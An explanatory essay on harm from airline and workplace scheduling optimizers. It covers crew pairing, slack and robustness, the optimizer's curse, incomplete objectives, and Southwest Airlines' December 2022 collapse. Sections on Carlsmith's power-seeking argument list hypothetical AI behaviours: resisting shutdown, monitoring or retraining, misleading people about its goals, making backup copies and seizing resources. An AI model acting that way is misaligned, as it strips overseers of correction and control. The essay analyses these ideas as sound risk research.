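# Harms from scheduling and logistics optimizers that involved no power-seeking

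## How scheduling optimizers work and what "agentic planning" means

Scheduling and logistics optimizers are programs that help decide who works where, when and how fast. Airlines use them to assign crews to flights, school districts to plan bus routes, shops to set shifts, and warehouses and delivery platforms to hand out tasks. Their methods come from operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that has been applied to airline problems since the late 1950s. The programs usually save money, and few people outside the trade notice them. But they have sometimes been involved in serious harm, including stranded passengers, school buses that ran hours late, warehouse injuries, and pay that changes from week to week for no visible reason.

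None of these programs tried to gain power or to stop people from switching it off. In an influential argument about AI, this behavior is central to the criterion for which systems deserve concern. If software without this tendency can do large-scale damage, the criterion may be too narrow. Or the damage may be smaller and of a different kind, with managers to blame for much of it. Judging this requires knowing what the programs do and what counts as a planner under the argument.

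### Choosing the cheapest set of trips

The people who set up an optimizer (or solver) give it an objective, the quantity to minimize or maximize, such as crew cost or deliveries per hour. They also specify the decision variables, which are the choices left open, and the constraints, which are rules every acceptable plan must satisfy, such as a legal limit on duty hours. The solver then searches the acceptable plans for the one that scores best on the objective.

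Airline crew scheduling is the classic example of a large scheduling problem. Labor is an airline's biggest cost after fuel, at 23.4% in the industry figures cited in *Airline crew scheduling* (Kasirzadeh, Saddoune and Soumis, 2017). Schedules are built from "pairings", which are trips that start and end at the crew's home base and last one to five days on short and medium routes. The task is to choose the cheapest set of pairings that covers every flight exactly once.

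In this example, four flights connect two cities, A and B, and some crews are based in each city. Flight 1 goes from A to B on Monday morning, and flight 4 goes from B to A that afternoon. Flight 2 goes from B to A on Tuesday morning, and flight 3 goes from A to B that afternoon. Only four round trips are possible. The costs below are invented, but they represent wages and hotel nights, which also make up a trip's cost in *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (2017), a paper on Air France's algorithms.

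| Trip | What the crew does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | Leaves A on Monday, sleeps in B, returns on Tuesday | 5 |
| {3,4} | Leaves B on Monday, sleeps in A, returns on Tuesday | 5 |
| {1,4} | Flies from A to B and back on Monday | 3 |
| {2,3} | Flies from B to A and back on Tuesday | 4 |

Each trip has a decision variable x, which is 1 if the solver selects the trip and 0 if it does not. The solver minimizes 5x₁₂ + 5x₃₄ + 3x₁₄ + 4x₂₃. Each flight adds one constraint. Flight 1, for instance, belongs to {1,2} and {1,4}, so x₁₂ + x₁₄ = 1. Only two plans satisfy all four constraints. Selecting {1,2} rules out {1,4} and {2,3}, since either would cover a flight twice, so the plan must also include {3,4}, for a total of 10. Selecting {1,4} likewise requires {2,3}, for a total of 7, so the solver picks this second plan.

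The full-size problem has the same form. *Airline Crew Scheduling* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives every legal trip p a cost c(p) and a variable x(p). The solver minimizes the sum of c(p)·x(p), and for each flight, the x(p) values of the trips that include it must add up to 1.

The problem is hard because there are so many possible trips. Wen and colleagues cite millions or even billions of possible crew schedules, so solvers use column generation, which starts with a small set of trips and adds a new one only if it could lower the total cost. Suppose the set holds only {1,2} and {3,4}, and the plan costs 10, or 2.5 per flight. At that rate two flights cost 5, but {1,4} covers two flights for 3, and {2,3} covers two for 4. The solver adds both, and the next round finds the plan that costs 7. On large problems the answer is usually within 1% of the optimum, according to Kasirzadeh and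 colleagues. Commercial solvers handle monthly schedules with tens of thousands of flights, according to *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark that now uses crew pairing as a test problem for language models.

The constraints come from regulators, unions and the airline itself. US rules, for example, require extra rest when a trip includes more than eight hours of flying in any 24-hour period. But some requirements that sound like rules enter the program as penalties. The model that Kasirzadeh and colleagues solve allows work to go uncovered but adds a penalty when it does, and someone has to choose the size of that penalty.

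### Planning ahead and recovering on the day

Airlines run this calculation weeks or months ahead. They first set the timetable, assign aircraft types, and route each aircraft through its maintenance stops, then cover the flights with unassigned crew trips. A further calculation turns those trips into monthly schedules for named crew members. The solver needs no updates from the airports at this stage because the flights haven't happened yet.

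Recovery means repairing the plan after a storm, a broken aircraft or a sick pilot disrupts it. The planning horizon shrinks to between one and four days, the airline needs a new plan within hours, and the aim is to return to the original schedule at the lowest cost. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Airline recovery problem under disruptions*, list the usual moves. An airline can delay or cancel flights, call up reserves, or send a crew to another airport as passengers (deadheading). It can also swap flights, so that a crew and aircraft that are on time take the next flight assigned to a late crew and aircraft, and the late ones take theirs.

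Airlines adopted optimization later and less completely for recovery than for planning. Clausen, Larsen and Larsen (2005), in *Disruption Management in the Airline Industry*, called airline planning one of the success stories of optimization, but found no planning tool that could cope with the complexity of the day of operation. Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, describe control centers that still often rely on manual adjustment and experience. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are presenting their own recovery solver, but the older literature they cite describes the same practice.

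A flight needs an aircraft and a crew in the same place at the same time, but airlines tend to repair aircraft routes first and crew schedules second. Rodrigues and colleagues found that, in large cases, splitting the two often makes it very hard to find any workable plan. Their model even allows required maintenance to be skipped, at a heavy penalty, because an outright ban can leave no feasible plan in a severe disruption.

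The other part is information. Their solver treats everything before a moment labeled "Current Time" as fixed. Each crew enters the calculation at the airport where the control center reports it, or at the place and time its last flight ended. If the report gives a location but no flight history, the program assumes that the crew has been there for an arbitrarily long time. An error in these entries can make the plan unworkable. In the four-flight example, suppose fog keeps flight 1 on the ground in A on Monday. If the record still shows its crew in B, the solver will assign them to flight 4. The plan will be legal and cheap, but the crew will not be able to carry it out. A faster search would produce the same plan sooner. In *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray*, Murray (2023) told the US Senate on behalf of Southwest Airlines' pilots that the airline's crew software "was never designed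 to look back". Murray also said that in December 2022 the airline's systems lost track of crew members and staff had to do the matching by hand.

### Carlsmith's definitions

The most explicit version of the argument that centers on power-seeking is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. (1) It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, plan agentically and are strategically aware. (2) There are strong incentives to build them. (3) Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems do seek power, causing roughly a trillion dollars or more in damage. (5) This power-seeking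 grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (6) That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Premise 1 includes the terms that matter for schedulers. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people and the environment would achieve. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models to plan.

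Carlsmith counts as agentic planners both AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. A thermostat does not qualify, because it does nothing close to planning with a model. A system that merely generates plans, such as a language model that completes the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", does not qualify either, unless it generates them in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, since its models cover only the game of Go.

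### Is a crew solver a planner?

A crew solver falls somewhere between AlphaGo and the writer of business plans. It has an objective and a model of the world, made up of flights, airports and times, and it searches for the plan that scores best. Carlsmith mentions algorithms that search over and evaluate sequences of actions as explicit versions of the kind of thinking the definition describes. A system can meet the definition even if it has goals only while working on a task, and even if it can only answer questions.

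The solver relies on people to publish its roster and fly the aircraft, but this seems to be weaker evidence against agentic planning than it first looks. AlphaGo also had a person place its stones in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Carlsmith does say that generating a plan is not the same as agentic planning, but a crew solver produces a particular roster because it scores best, and a system writing a business plan need not choose its plan that way.

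A better reason for doubt is that the variables in the plan represent actions that crews, not the solver, will take. A solver that runs once a month receives no data on whether the crews took them, while AlphaGo receives the new position after every move and plans again. A recovery solver that staff rerun on fresh data throughout a disrupted day is closer to AlphaGo, and a dispatch program that sends orders to drivers with no human in between is closer still.

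Whether a system counts as an agentic planner also depends on what is included in the system. Carlsmith allows for planners built from parts that are not themselves planners, and for people who perform some of the steps. If a human step does not meaningfully constrain the result, it may not matter that a human performs it. An airline whose controllers approve whatever the solver proposes has something close to an automated planner, but an airline whose controllers overrule the same software every hour does not. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats agency as a spectrum, which fits these cases better than a yes or no.

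So "non-agentic" is a disputable label for a crew solver. Anyone who argues that these systems did harm *without planning* is on soft ground.

The solver clearly lacks strategic awareness. Its model contains flights, bases, duty hours and wages, but no variable for the control center, the computer that runs the program or the off switch, so it cannot represent what more power would bring. Carlsmith's 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, divides the conditions for dangerous power-seeking more finely. For instance, planning must drive the system's behavior, its search must include options for seizing power, and the system must rate one of those options above the best alternative. Carlsmith argues there that existing AI agents meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation. A crew solver does not meet the search condition, because every plan it can consider is a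 set of crew trips.

### What "no power-seeking" means in practice

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over people or resources because that control helps to achieve an objective. Carlsmith's examples include hacking, making backup copies, acquiring extra computing resources, misleading people about goals, and resisting attempts to monitor, retrain or shut down the system. The cases of scheduling harm involve no such behavior. Staff can stop the run, change a penalty, or discard the roster and write one by hand, and the program does nothing to prevent it.

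Doing without the program may still be very hard. An airline that has let its manual procedures lapse cannot easily return to them in the middle of a storm. Carlsmith's list includes increasing human reliance on a system, but as something the system would bring about for its own ends. Here the reliance came from managers' decisions and the size of the network.

Carlsmith's example of harm without power-seeking resembles a scheduling failure. Designers want a system to send electricity to towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives causes it to supply only town A during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but Carlsmith thinks such harm is easier to contain because the system doesn't try to acquire more computers or keep its place on the grid.

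### Other explanations for the damage

If the programs did not seek power, the damage needs another explanation, and the main suspects are brittleness, harmful proxies and opacity.

Brittleness means working well under expected conditions and failing badly outside them. In the four-flight example, the plan that costs 7 is somewhat brittle because the crew of flight 1 must also fly flight 4 on Monday afternoon. If flight 1 lands late enough, flight 4 has no crew. Under the plan that costs 10, that crew has the whole night before its next departure, and a fresh crew from B flies flight 4. This plan has more *slack*, meaning spare time, staff or equipment that can absorb a delay. The solver chose the cheaper plan because the objective put no value on slack. Kohl, Larsen and colleagues (2004), in *Airline Disruption Management*, observed that over the previous decade airlines had likewise pursued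 optimal schedules with very little slack. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) adds that most airlines have had fewer resources available since the COVID pandemic, which leaves them more exposed to disruption.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. Planned crew cost is a proxy for a well-run airline, and items per hour is a proxy for good warehouse work. A proxy does harm when it leaves out something that matters, such as the health of workers' backs, and the optimizer finds plans that score well at its expense. This is close to what Carlsmith calls misaligned behavior, in which a system competently pursues an objective that has something wrong with it. Brittleness often looks more like plain breakdown, but it overlaps with proxy failure. For example, the plan that costs 7 is fragile because the objective leaves out the cost of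 a delay.

Opacity means that the people affected by a decision, or the system's operators, cannot see how the system reached it. It matters most in *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, time, pay, monitor or discipline workers. A driver who stops getting offers may be unable to find out whether the cause is low demand, a poor rating or a change in the formula. Opacity also affects operators. Rodrigues and colleagues list explainability among the barriers that have kept recovery models out of control centers, where a human has to stay involved in the decision.

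People chose the objectives for all of this software. They decided what to measure, how much slack to pay for and how much to tell the workforce, so for each case we can also ask what the smallest adequate repair would have been. Sometimes it is a new term in the objective or more current data on where the crews are, and sometimes it is a manager hiring more people without changing the program.

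## What theory predicts about fragile plans and omitted costs

In the four-flight example, the solver may well have been right to choose the plan with less slack. Slack costs money every day, and on most days nobody needs it. Whether the tighter plan is better depends on how often delays happen and how much they cost.

### When slack is worth buying

Suppose a crew flies five legs in a day. A delay on any of the first four cancels all the later ones, at a cost of 50 each. Slack that prevents this costs 20. (The numbers are again invented.) If p is the chance of a delay on each leg, the crew flies its second leg with probability 1 − p, its third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. On average, the tight plan therefore loses

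50 × [4 − (1 − p) − (1 − p)² − (1 − p)³ − (1 − p)⁴].

With a 1% chance of delay per leg, this comes to about 5, so the solver is right to leave out slack that costs 20. At 10% it comes to about 45, and the slack is worth including. The two plans cost the same when p is about 4.2%. A solver that assumes p is 1% will leave out the slack, which is optimal under its model but wrong when a storm pushes p above 4.2%.

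Storms are rare, though, and the airline has to choose a plan weeks before it knows the weather. If 5% of days are stormy, the tight plan loses about 7 a day on average, far less than 20. So an airline could model storms at the right frequency and still choose the tight plan.

The cost of each cancellation can change the answer. On an ordinary day, the airline can call a reserve crew or rebook passengers on the next flight. When hundreds of crews miss their flights on the same day, the reserves and empty seats run out. If each cancellation costs 500 on those days, the tight plan loses about 27 a day on average, and slack is cheaper. A model that prices every cancellation at 50 will wrongly favor the tight plan, however good its weather forecast is.

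### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness* (2004), by the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, is the best-known treatment of the trade-off between cost and protection. Allen Soyster's 1973 method protected a plan against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once, which is safe but expensive. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number, Γ (gamma), and the solver finds the best plan that still works if any Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary plan, and raising it gives more protection at a higher cost.

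For example, a maintenance hangar might have 100 jobs to finish in a month, each of which may take up to an hour more or less than planned. Soyster's method would reserve 100 spare hours. With Γ set to 31, the hangar reserves only 31 hours. Bertsimas and Sim proved that the chance of running out of time is then at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain quantities. With n = 100, this limit is below 1%.

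But the formula holds only if jobs overrun independently and are as likely to finish early as late. A shortage of mechanics that adds half an hour to every job would use up 50 hours, and the hangar has only 31. Storms cause the same problem because they delay many crews at once. The planner can guard against such shared delays only by choosing a larger Γ or modeling the common cause directly.

Some airline research penalizes fragility instead of guarding against a worst case. *Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* (Schrotenboer, Wenneker and colleagues, 2022) describes the schedules from one earlier method, which ignored robustness, as "extremely fragile". The paper examines how an airline should choose which reserves to use when crew members call in sick in the days before a flight. Using a reserve now may leave nobody for the next absence, so the paper's method adds a penalty for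 the expected shortage of reserves on the day of the flight. On data from a medium-sized Dutch airline, this led to fewer cancellations and last-minute changes than schedule repairs that ignored the shortage.

### How much protection costs in tests

Tail assignment means deciding which individual aircraft flies which flights. Air France adds fixed time buffers between flights, according to *Managing delay in tail assignment* (Baty and Parmentier, 2026). The buffers are simple but often leave the solver with no workable plan, so staff have to fix the problem by hand. Baty and Parmentier instead gave the solver a set of delay scenarios and a delay cost that climbs more steeply as delays get longer. Across 129 past planning problems from Air France, the new plans cost 21% more to operate than plans that ignored delay, but they cut delay costs by 79% and total costs by 62%.

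An airline shouldn't expect savings on that scale. The comparison plans had no buffers at all, which made them unrealistically cheap to operate and prone to delay, as Baty and Parmentier acknowledge. Some savings are still believable, and the study also suggests a technical reason why planners leave delay out. A standard solver needed 5 seconds on average when it ignored delay. With a single delay scenario, the average rose to half an hour, and the solver could not prove an optimum for any of the largest problems within an hour. Baty and Parmentier's own algorithm performs much better, but it can take hours.

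The placement of slack in a schedule may matter more than the total amount. Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero (2026), in *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling*, tested this on ten sets of operations from a private hospital in Madrid. For each operation, their solver chooses an acceptable risk of overrun, α, from a list of values between 0.5% and 10%. It adds a buffer of √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations to the expected duration, which keeps the risk at or below α whatever the shape of the distribution. They replayed each schedule using the durations the hospital had recorded.

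| How the schedule allows for overruns | Longest delay (minutes) | 95th-percentile delay (minutes) | Overtime (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average durations, no buffer | 631 | 626 | 597 |
| 30% added to every operation | 194 | 101 | 598 |
| 50% added to every operation | 353 | 182 | 603 |
| Buffer chosen for each operation | 22 | 7 | 347 |

Adding a 50% buffer to every block did worse than adding 30%, because longer blocks are harder to pack into a day. The schedule with no buffer is probably worse than real practice, since the hospital's planners add buffers informally. These results come from only one hospital. In a case study of a Singapore hospital, *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) also reports savings from planning for uncertain patient numbers.

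A solver will build protection into a plan if the objective penalizes delay and the estimates behind it are roughly right, so optimization doesn't have to produce brittle plans.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A solver compares many plans by their estimated costs, and some of those estimates are too low by chance. The plan with the lowest estimated cost is especially likely to have an estimate that is too low.

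In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate. This effect, the optimizer's curse, occurs even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average before anyone makes a choice. In their illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than they expected.

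The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. A crew solver chooses among far more than three plans, which tends to increase the expected disappointment, but many of those plans share the same trips and therefore the same errors, which reduces it.

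The curse makes the cost estimate too low, but it doesn't necessarily make the decision wrong. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar result in 2007, stresses this point. The plan that looks cheapest may be the cheapest, but an airline that trusts the estimate may set aside too little money and too few reserve crews.

An optimizer can choose the wrong plan when some estimates are noisier than others. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the average for similar options and adjusts noisier estimates more. Suppose plan A appears to save 10, with almost no error in the estimate. Plan B appears to save 12, but half of the variance in estimates of this kind is noise. If similar plans save nothing on average, the corrected figure for B is 6, and A is the better choice. Estimates for tight schedules are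 likely to be the noisier ones, because the cost of a tight schedule depends on how far delays spread on bad days, and an airline has few bad days to learn from.

More computing power does little to fix these problems. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a bound that shows why. If the estimated value of every plan is within ε of its true expected value, and the solver gets within δ of the best estimated value, then the chosen plan falls short of the truly best one by at most 2ε + δ. Better search reduces only δ, and crew solvers are usually within 1% of the optimum already. In the five-leg example on a stormy day, the search is perfect, so δ is zero, but the tight plan costs 45 instead of the estimated 5, so ε is about 40. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 80. The actual loss is 25, because slack would have cost 20.

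The same bias arises when a solver minimizes average cost over past data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. In simulations reported in *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022), when the solver minimized expected cost alone, the actual cost in bad cases was more than double the estimate. The gap was smaller for methods that gave extra weight to bad outcomes.

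This should also make us cautious about the savings people claim for optimizers. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, reviewed 55 papers from a leading management journal that estimated a model, used it to choose a policy, and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 also used a model of the same kind to measure the improvement. Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%.

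There may still be real gains. Bastani and colleagues criticize one team's refugee-matching results, but that team has begun measuring gains without a model, and Bastani and colleagues call the early results promising. By this standard, Caserta and colleagues' surgery schedules, tested on recorded durations, are better evidence than Baty and Parmentier's Air France plans, tested on delay scenarios.

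### When the objective leaves out a cost

Better estimates don't help if the objective omits something important. Suppose a workplace sets a work rate r, which is capped at 250. Output is worth 10r, and the harm to workers is 0.05r². Because harm grows faster than output, the value of output minus harm peaks at a rate of 100. A solver that maximizes only output will raise the rate to the cap of 250.

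| Harm included in the objective | Rate chosen | Value of output | True harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Half of it | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| None of it | 250 | 2,500 | 3,125 | −625 |

The outcome depends heavily on the constraints. Even if the objective ignored harm, a cap of 150 would leave a net value of 375, and a cap of 100 would give the best result. A badly designed penalty may not change the chosen rate at all. For example, harm averages 5 per unit of work at the best rate, but subtracting 5 per unit makes the objective 10r − 5r, which still rises all the way to the cap. The penalty per unit has to grow with the rate, as the harm per unit does.

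*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more general result about incomplete objectives. In its model, a human cares about L features of the world, and a robot optimizes an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The human always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means giving up some of another. Each feature also has a minimum level. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective reaches its maximum, or grows without limit if there is no maximum.

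If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that feature a little further and use the freed resources to increase one that counts. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it does harm. For any level of human well-being, however low, optimization will eventually bring the human down to that level or below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough, whichever features the objective includes. The theorem also requires the set of states that are both possible and at least that good to be *compact*. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns to each feature help to meet this condition.

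The work-rate example has the same structure. Without the cap, the net value falls without limit as the rate rises. The cap limits the damage by limiting how far workers' health can fall.

Early results can be misleading because incomplete objectives often work well at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. Total value rises, levels off, and then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. In the work-rate example, too, every increase up to 100 is an improvement, so a trial at low rates would not reveal the problem with the objective.

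An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something it shouldn't. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal but must then wait a long time. If the objective also gives one-twentieth of that reward for each period spent in an intermediate state, the agent scores best by staying there and never reaching the goal. The size of an error in an objective therefore doesn't reliably predict how much damage it will do.

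### Correcting the objective

None of these results requires power-seeking. The robot in the theorem does harm just by moving resources toward the features its objective includes. But the remedies depend on the robot not resisting people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted features at their current levels, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In scheduling, a limit on duty hours or work rate partly does this, but only for harms that somebody has thought of. The other is for the human to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the features that matter most then. They prove that this helps as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. They add that the robot must not hinder the human from adjusting the objective.

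Schedulers meet that last condition, since they can't resist a change. The condition about speed is harder to meet in an airline disruption, where staff may have only hours. For slower harms, such as injuries from a high work rate, the theory implies the damage should continue only while the people who control the objective don't know about it, can't find a better objective, or don't mind.

We can't tell which of these is the case from the mathematics, which assumes a single human who cares about all the features, including the omitted ones. In a workplace, the company may receive the 10r while workers bear most of the 0.05r². If the company bears none of the harm, a rate of 250 is its best choice, and the solver is doing what the company wants. The net value is −625 whether managers overlooked the harm or knew about it and accepted it. To tell which happened with warehouse quotas, we need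 evidence about what managers knew and what they did when they found out.

Fragile plans raise the same difficulty. India's aviation regulator listed "over-optimisation" among the causes of mass cancellations at the airline IndiGo, but that could mean a solver had poor delay estimates or that managers understood the risk and chose not to pay for reserves. We also can't tell from the theory how often real planners meet its conditions. The theorem describes a robot that never stops optimizing, whereas a crew solver plans one month at a time, under legal and union rules that may stop it well before the harm outweighs the savings.

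## Southwest Airlines, December 2022: testimony, regulators' findings and a statistical reconstruction

In late December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott disrupted airlines across the United States. Many recovered quickly, but Southwest Airlines kept canceling flights well after the worst weather because it could no longer match its crews to its planes. It didn't return to a normal schedule until December 30.

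The collapse stranded about two million passengers. The pilots' union counts 16,700 canceled flights, and Southwest's *Earnings Call Transcript* for the last quarter of 2022 reports more than 16,700 up to December 31. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) lists more than 16,900 flights canceled or significantly delayed up to January 2. Southwest put the cost at $620 million after tax.

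Most of the public evidence about the causes comes from the airline and the union. They disagree about who was to blame, but their accounts of the events mostly match.

### The storm in Denver and Chicago

On December 20, Southwest's managers told the union that Chicago's Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights. According to Murray, the union's president, the managers thought they had ample time to process the cancellations. The next night Denver had whiteout conditions and a temperature of −8°F.

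Southwest's chief operating officer told the US Senate that the weather was worse than forecast (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). The cold affected the jet bridges' hydraulics and the fuel in ground vehicles, and the airline struggled to de-ice its planes fast enough. It canceled almost every Denver flight from the evening of December 21 to the morning of December 23, and almost every Midway flight from midday on December 22 through December 23.

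These were Southwest's two largest stations and two of its eleven crew bases, and a quarter of its flight crews started their trips there. Those trips usually last three days and cross the whole network. If a crew can't leave Denver on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights may also have no crew, even if they connect two cities with clear skies.

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before a storm, which gives its crew schedulers time to plan. Watterson testified that this time communication broke down between the operations center, the airports and the scheduling office, and the airline canceled flight after flight shortly before departure. According to Murray, schedulers on December 22 had already built the next day's crew plans, with allowances for delays, duty limits and rest. The new cancellations made those plans useless, and they had to start again.

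### One program for planes and another for crews

Southwest used separate optimizers to recover from disruptions. The Baker, an in-house program, re-routes aircraft and passengers. SkySolver, a GE product that several airlines use, reassigns pilots and flight attendants. The Baker took little account of crews, so it could send a plane to a city where nobody was available to fly it onward. SkySolver's solutions for pilots and flight attendants could then contradict the Baker's plan. Murray says this made the recovery plan of December 23 ineffective.

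Many airlines repair aircraft routes before crew schedules, so the split can't fully explain why Southwest did so much worse than the others. SkySolver also had a more specific weakness, which Watterson explained to investors in January 2023, in remarks published by MarketBeat. The program repairs the schedules of individual crew members and finds crews for uncovered flights. But it can repair a schedule only until that person's next assignment begins. After that, someone has to correct the schedule by hand, and until they do, SkySolver can't assign that person to an uncovered flight.

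Suppose a pilot is due to fly from Denver to Phoenix at noon and from Phoenix to Las Vegas at four, and Southwest cancels the noon flight. If a scheduler processes the change by four, SkySolver can find the pilot other work. After four, the pilot's schedule shows a flight out of Phoenix, so SkySolver can't reassign the pilot, who is still in Denver, rested and legally allowed to fly.

This deadline can turn a temporary overload into a lasting one. To use invented numbers, suppose the office can repair 60 schedules an hour with the software but only 10 by hand, and each repair must happen within ten hours. If cancellations disrupt 50 schedules an hour, the office keeps up. If a storm raises this to 90, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After 20 hours it reaches 600 schedules, which is ten hours of work with the software. An office that handles them in order now starts to miss the deadline and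 has to work by hand. Even if the storm ends and the rate falls back to 50, the backlog keeps growing by 40 an hour.

Real schedulers can set priorities, and the switch to manual work would be less sudden than in this example. But the example fits the timing Southwest described. Watterson testified that a weather event on December 21 had become a crew scheduling event by December 24.

### Lost crews, empty planes and the reset

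Over Christmas weekend, the scheduling office told dispatchers that it couldn't handle any more inquiries. Crew members who phoned in waited for hours, if they got through at all. Some crew lists were wrong, and the airline lost track of some crew members. It couldn't book hotel rooms fast enough, so crews went without proper rest, which left more flights without crews. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours.

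Southwest had enough pilots overall. According to Murray, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots traveled as passengers on each day of the disruption. One spent five days at work without flying a plane and finished in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from base. Murray also says that nearly all the canceled flights had an assigned captain and first officer when Southwest canceled them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pilot assigned on paper may have been in another city.

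The airline also flew 517 empty flights to get planes and crews back into position. Many were on routes where it had canceled passenger flights, so stranded travelers watched empty planes leave for the cities they were trying to reach.

On December 26, Southwest decided to cut most of its schedule for three days. It flew about 1,500 flights a day from December 27 to 29, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, according to the *Final Summary and Action Plan* from Southwest Airlines (2023). Murray criticizes managers for canceling any flight that appeared to have no crew without asking dispatchers who was available, which broke even more connections between crews and planes. Watterson calls the reset a success because the airline ran smoothly at the reduced level and then returned to a full schedule with few problems. Both could be right, since the cuts may have made matters worse at first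 but also left a problem small enough for people to solve by hand.

### Weather or neglect

The union blames poor preparation for the storm, outdated crew systems and leaders who ignored warnings. Murray says the union had been warning since 2014 that the airline's scheduling technology and processes were failing. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost Southwest $75 million, again because it couldn't manage its crews. In a podcast in November 2022, Murray said the airline was one thunderstorm or router failure away from "a complete meltdown", perhaps at Christmas. On December 7, Southwest announced a $430 million dividend.

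The union bargains with the airline over its members' contracts, so it has a reason to blame management. It had also predicted trouble for eight years, and a warning repeated for that long is likely to come true eventually. The 2021 episode is stronger evidence than these warnings because it was recent and had much the same cause. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, had also told reporters in November 2022 that the airline's growth "got ahead of the tools that we have".

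After the collapse, Jordan denied that technology had caused it. In an interview that Murray quotes, he described a weather event that became a problem of routing crews and aircraft. He said this pushed the technology past the point where it could help, because it had to "solve problems that were already in the past".

Southwest's emphasis changed over time. On December 26, Watterson told employees that planes were available but that the technology couldn't match crews to them. In January, he described the gap in SkySolver as the most notable cause the airline knew of so far. On February 9, he told the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee that the root cause was a lack of "winter operations resiliency" (*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). The final summary, which draws on a review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, lists three root causes: too little winter equipment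 and staff, waves of late cancellations that forced people to work by hand, and poor communication between teams. A company can legitimately change its view after an investigation, and these explanations are compatible. The storm and the equipment shortages explain why the cancellations began, and the crew systems explain why they lasted so long.

Other airlines are the best available comparison. Murray says they used SkySolver during the same storm "without issue", which suggests that the fault lay in how Southwest used it. Watterson told investors that the gap in SkySolver existed because no other airline had asked GE to close it. Both statements can be true, because the product had the weakness all along but an airline would discover it only after falling far behind on its schedule repairs. Southwest did fall far behind, and one of its executives admitted in Southwest Airlines' *December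 Disruption* that its inability to recover was "an outlier in the industry".

The comparison is imperfect because Southwest's network is unusual. Most large US airlines send planes and crews out from a few hubs and back again, while Southwest's point-to-point network moves them through a chain of cities. Senator Maria Cantwell suggested at the hearing that this made recovery harder. The union and the airline both defend the network, but neither is neutral, since pilots and managers see it as Southwest's main advantage. According to Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan*, Jordan told investors in March 2023 that the collapse called for no structural changes to the network.

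### Reconstructing the collapse from flight records

Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the collapse in *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows*, using public departure and arrival records rather than either side's account. They used the records to estimate unrecorded quantities, such as the number of planes at each airport in the morning.

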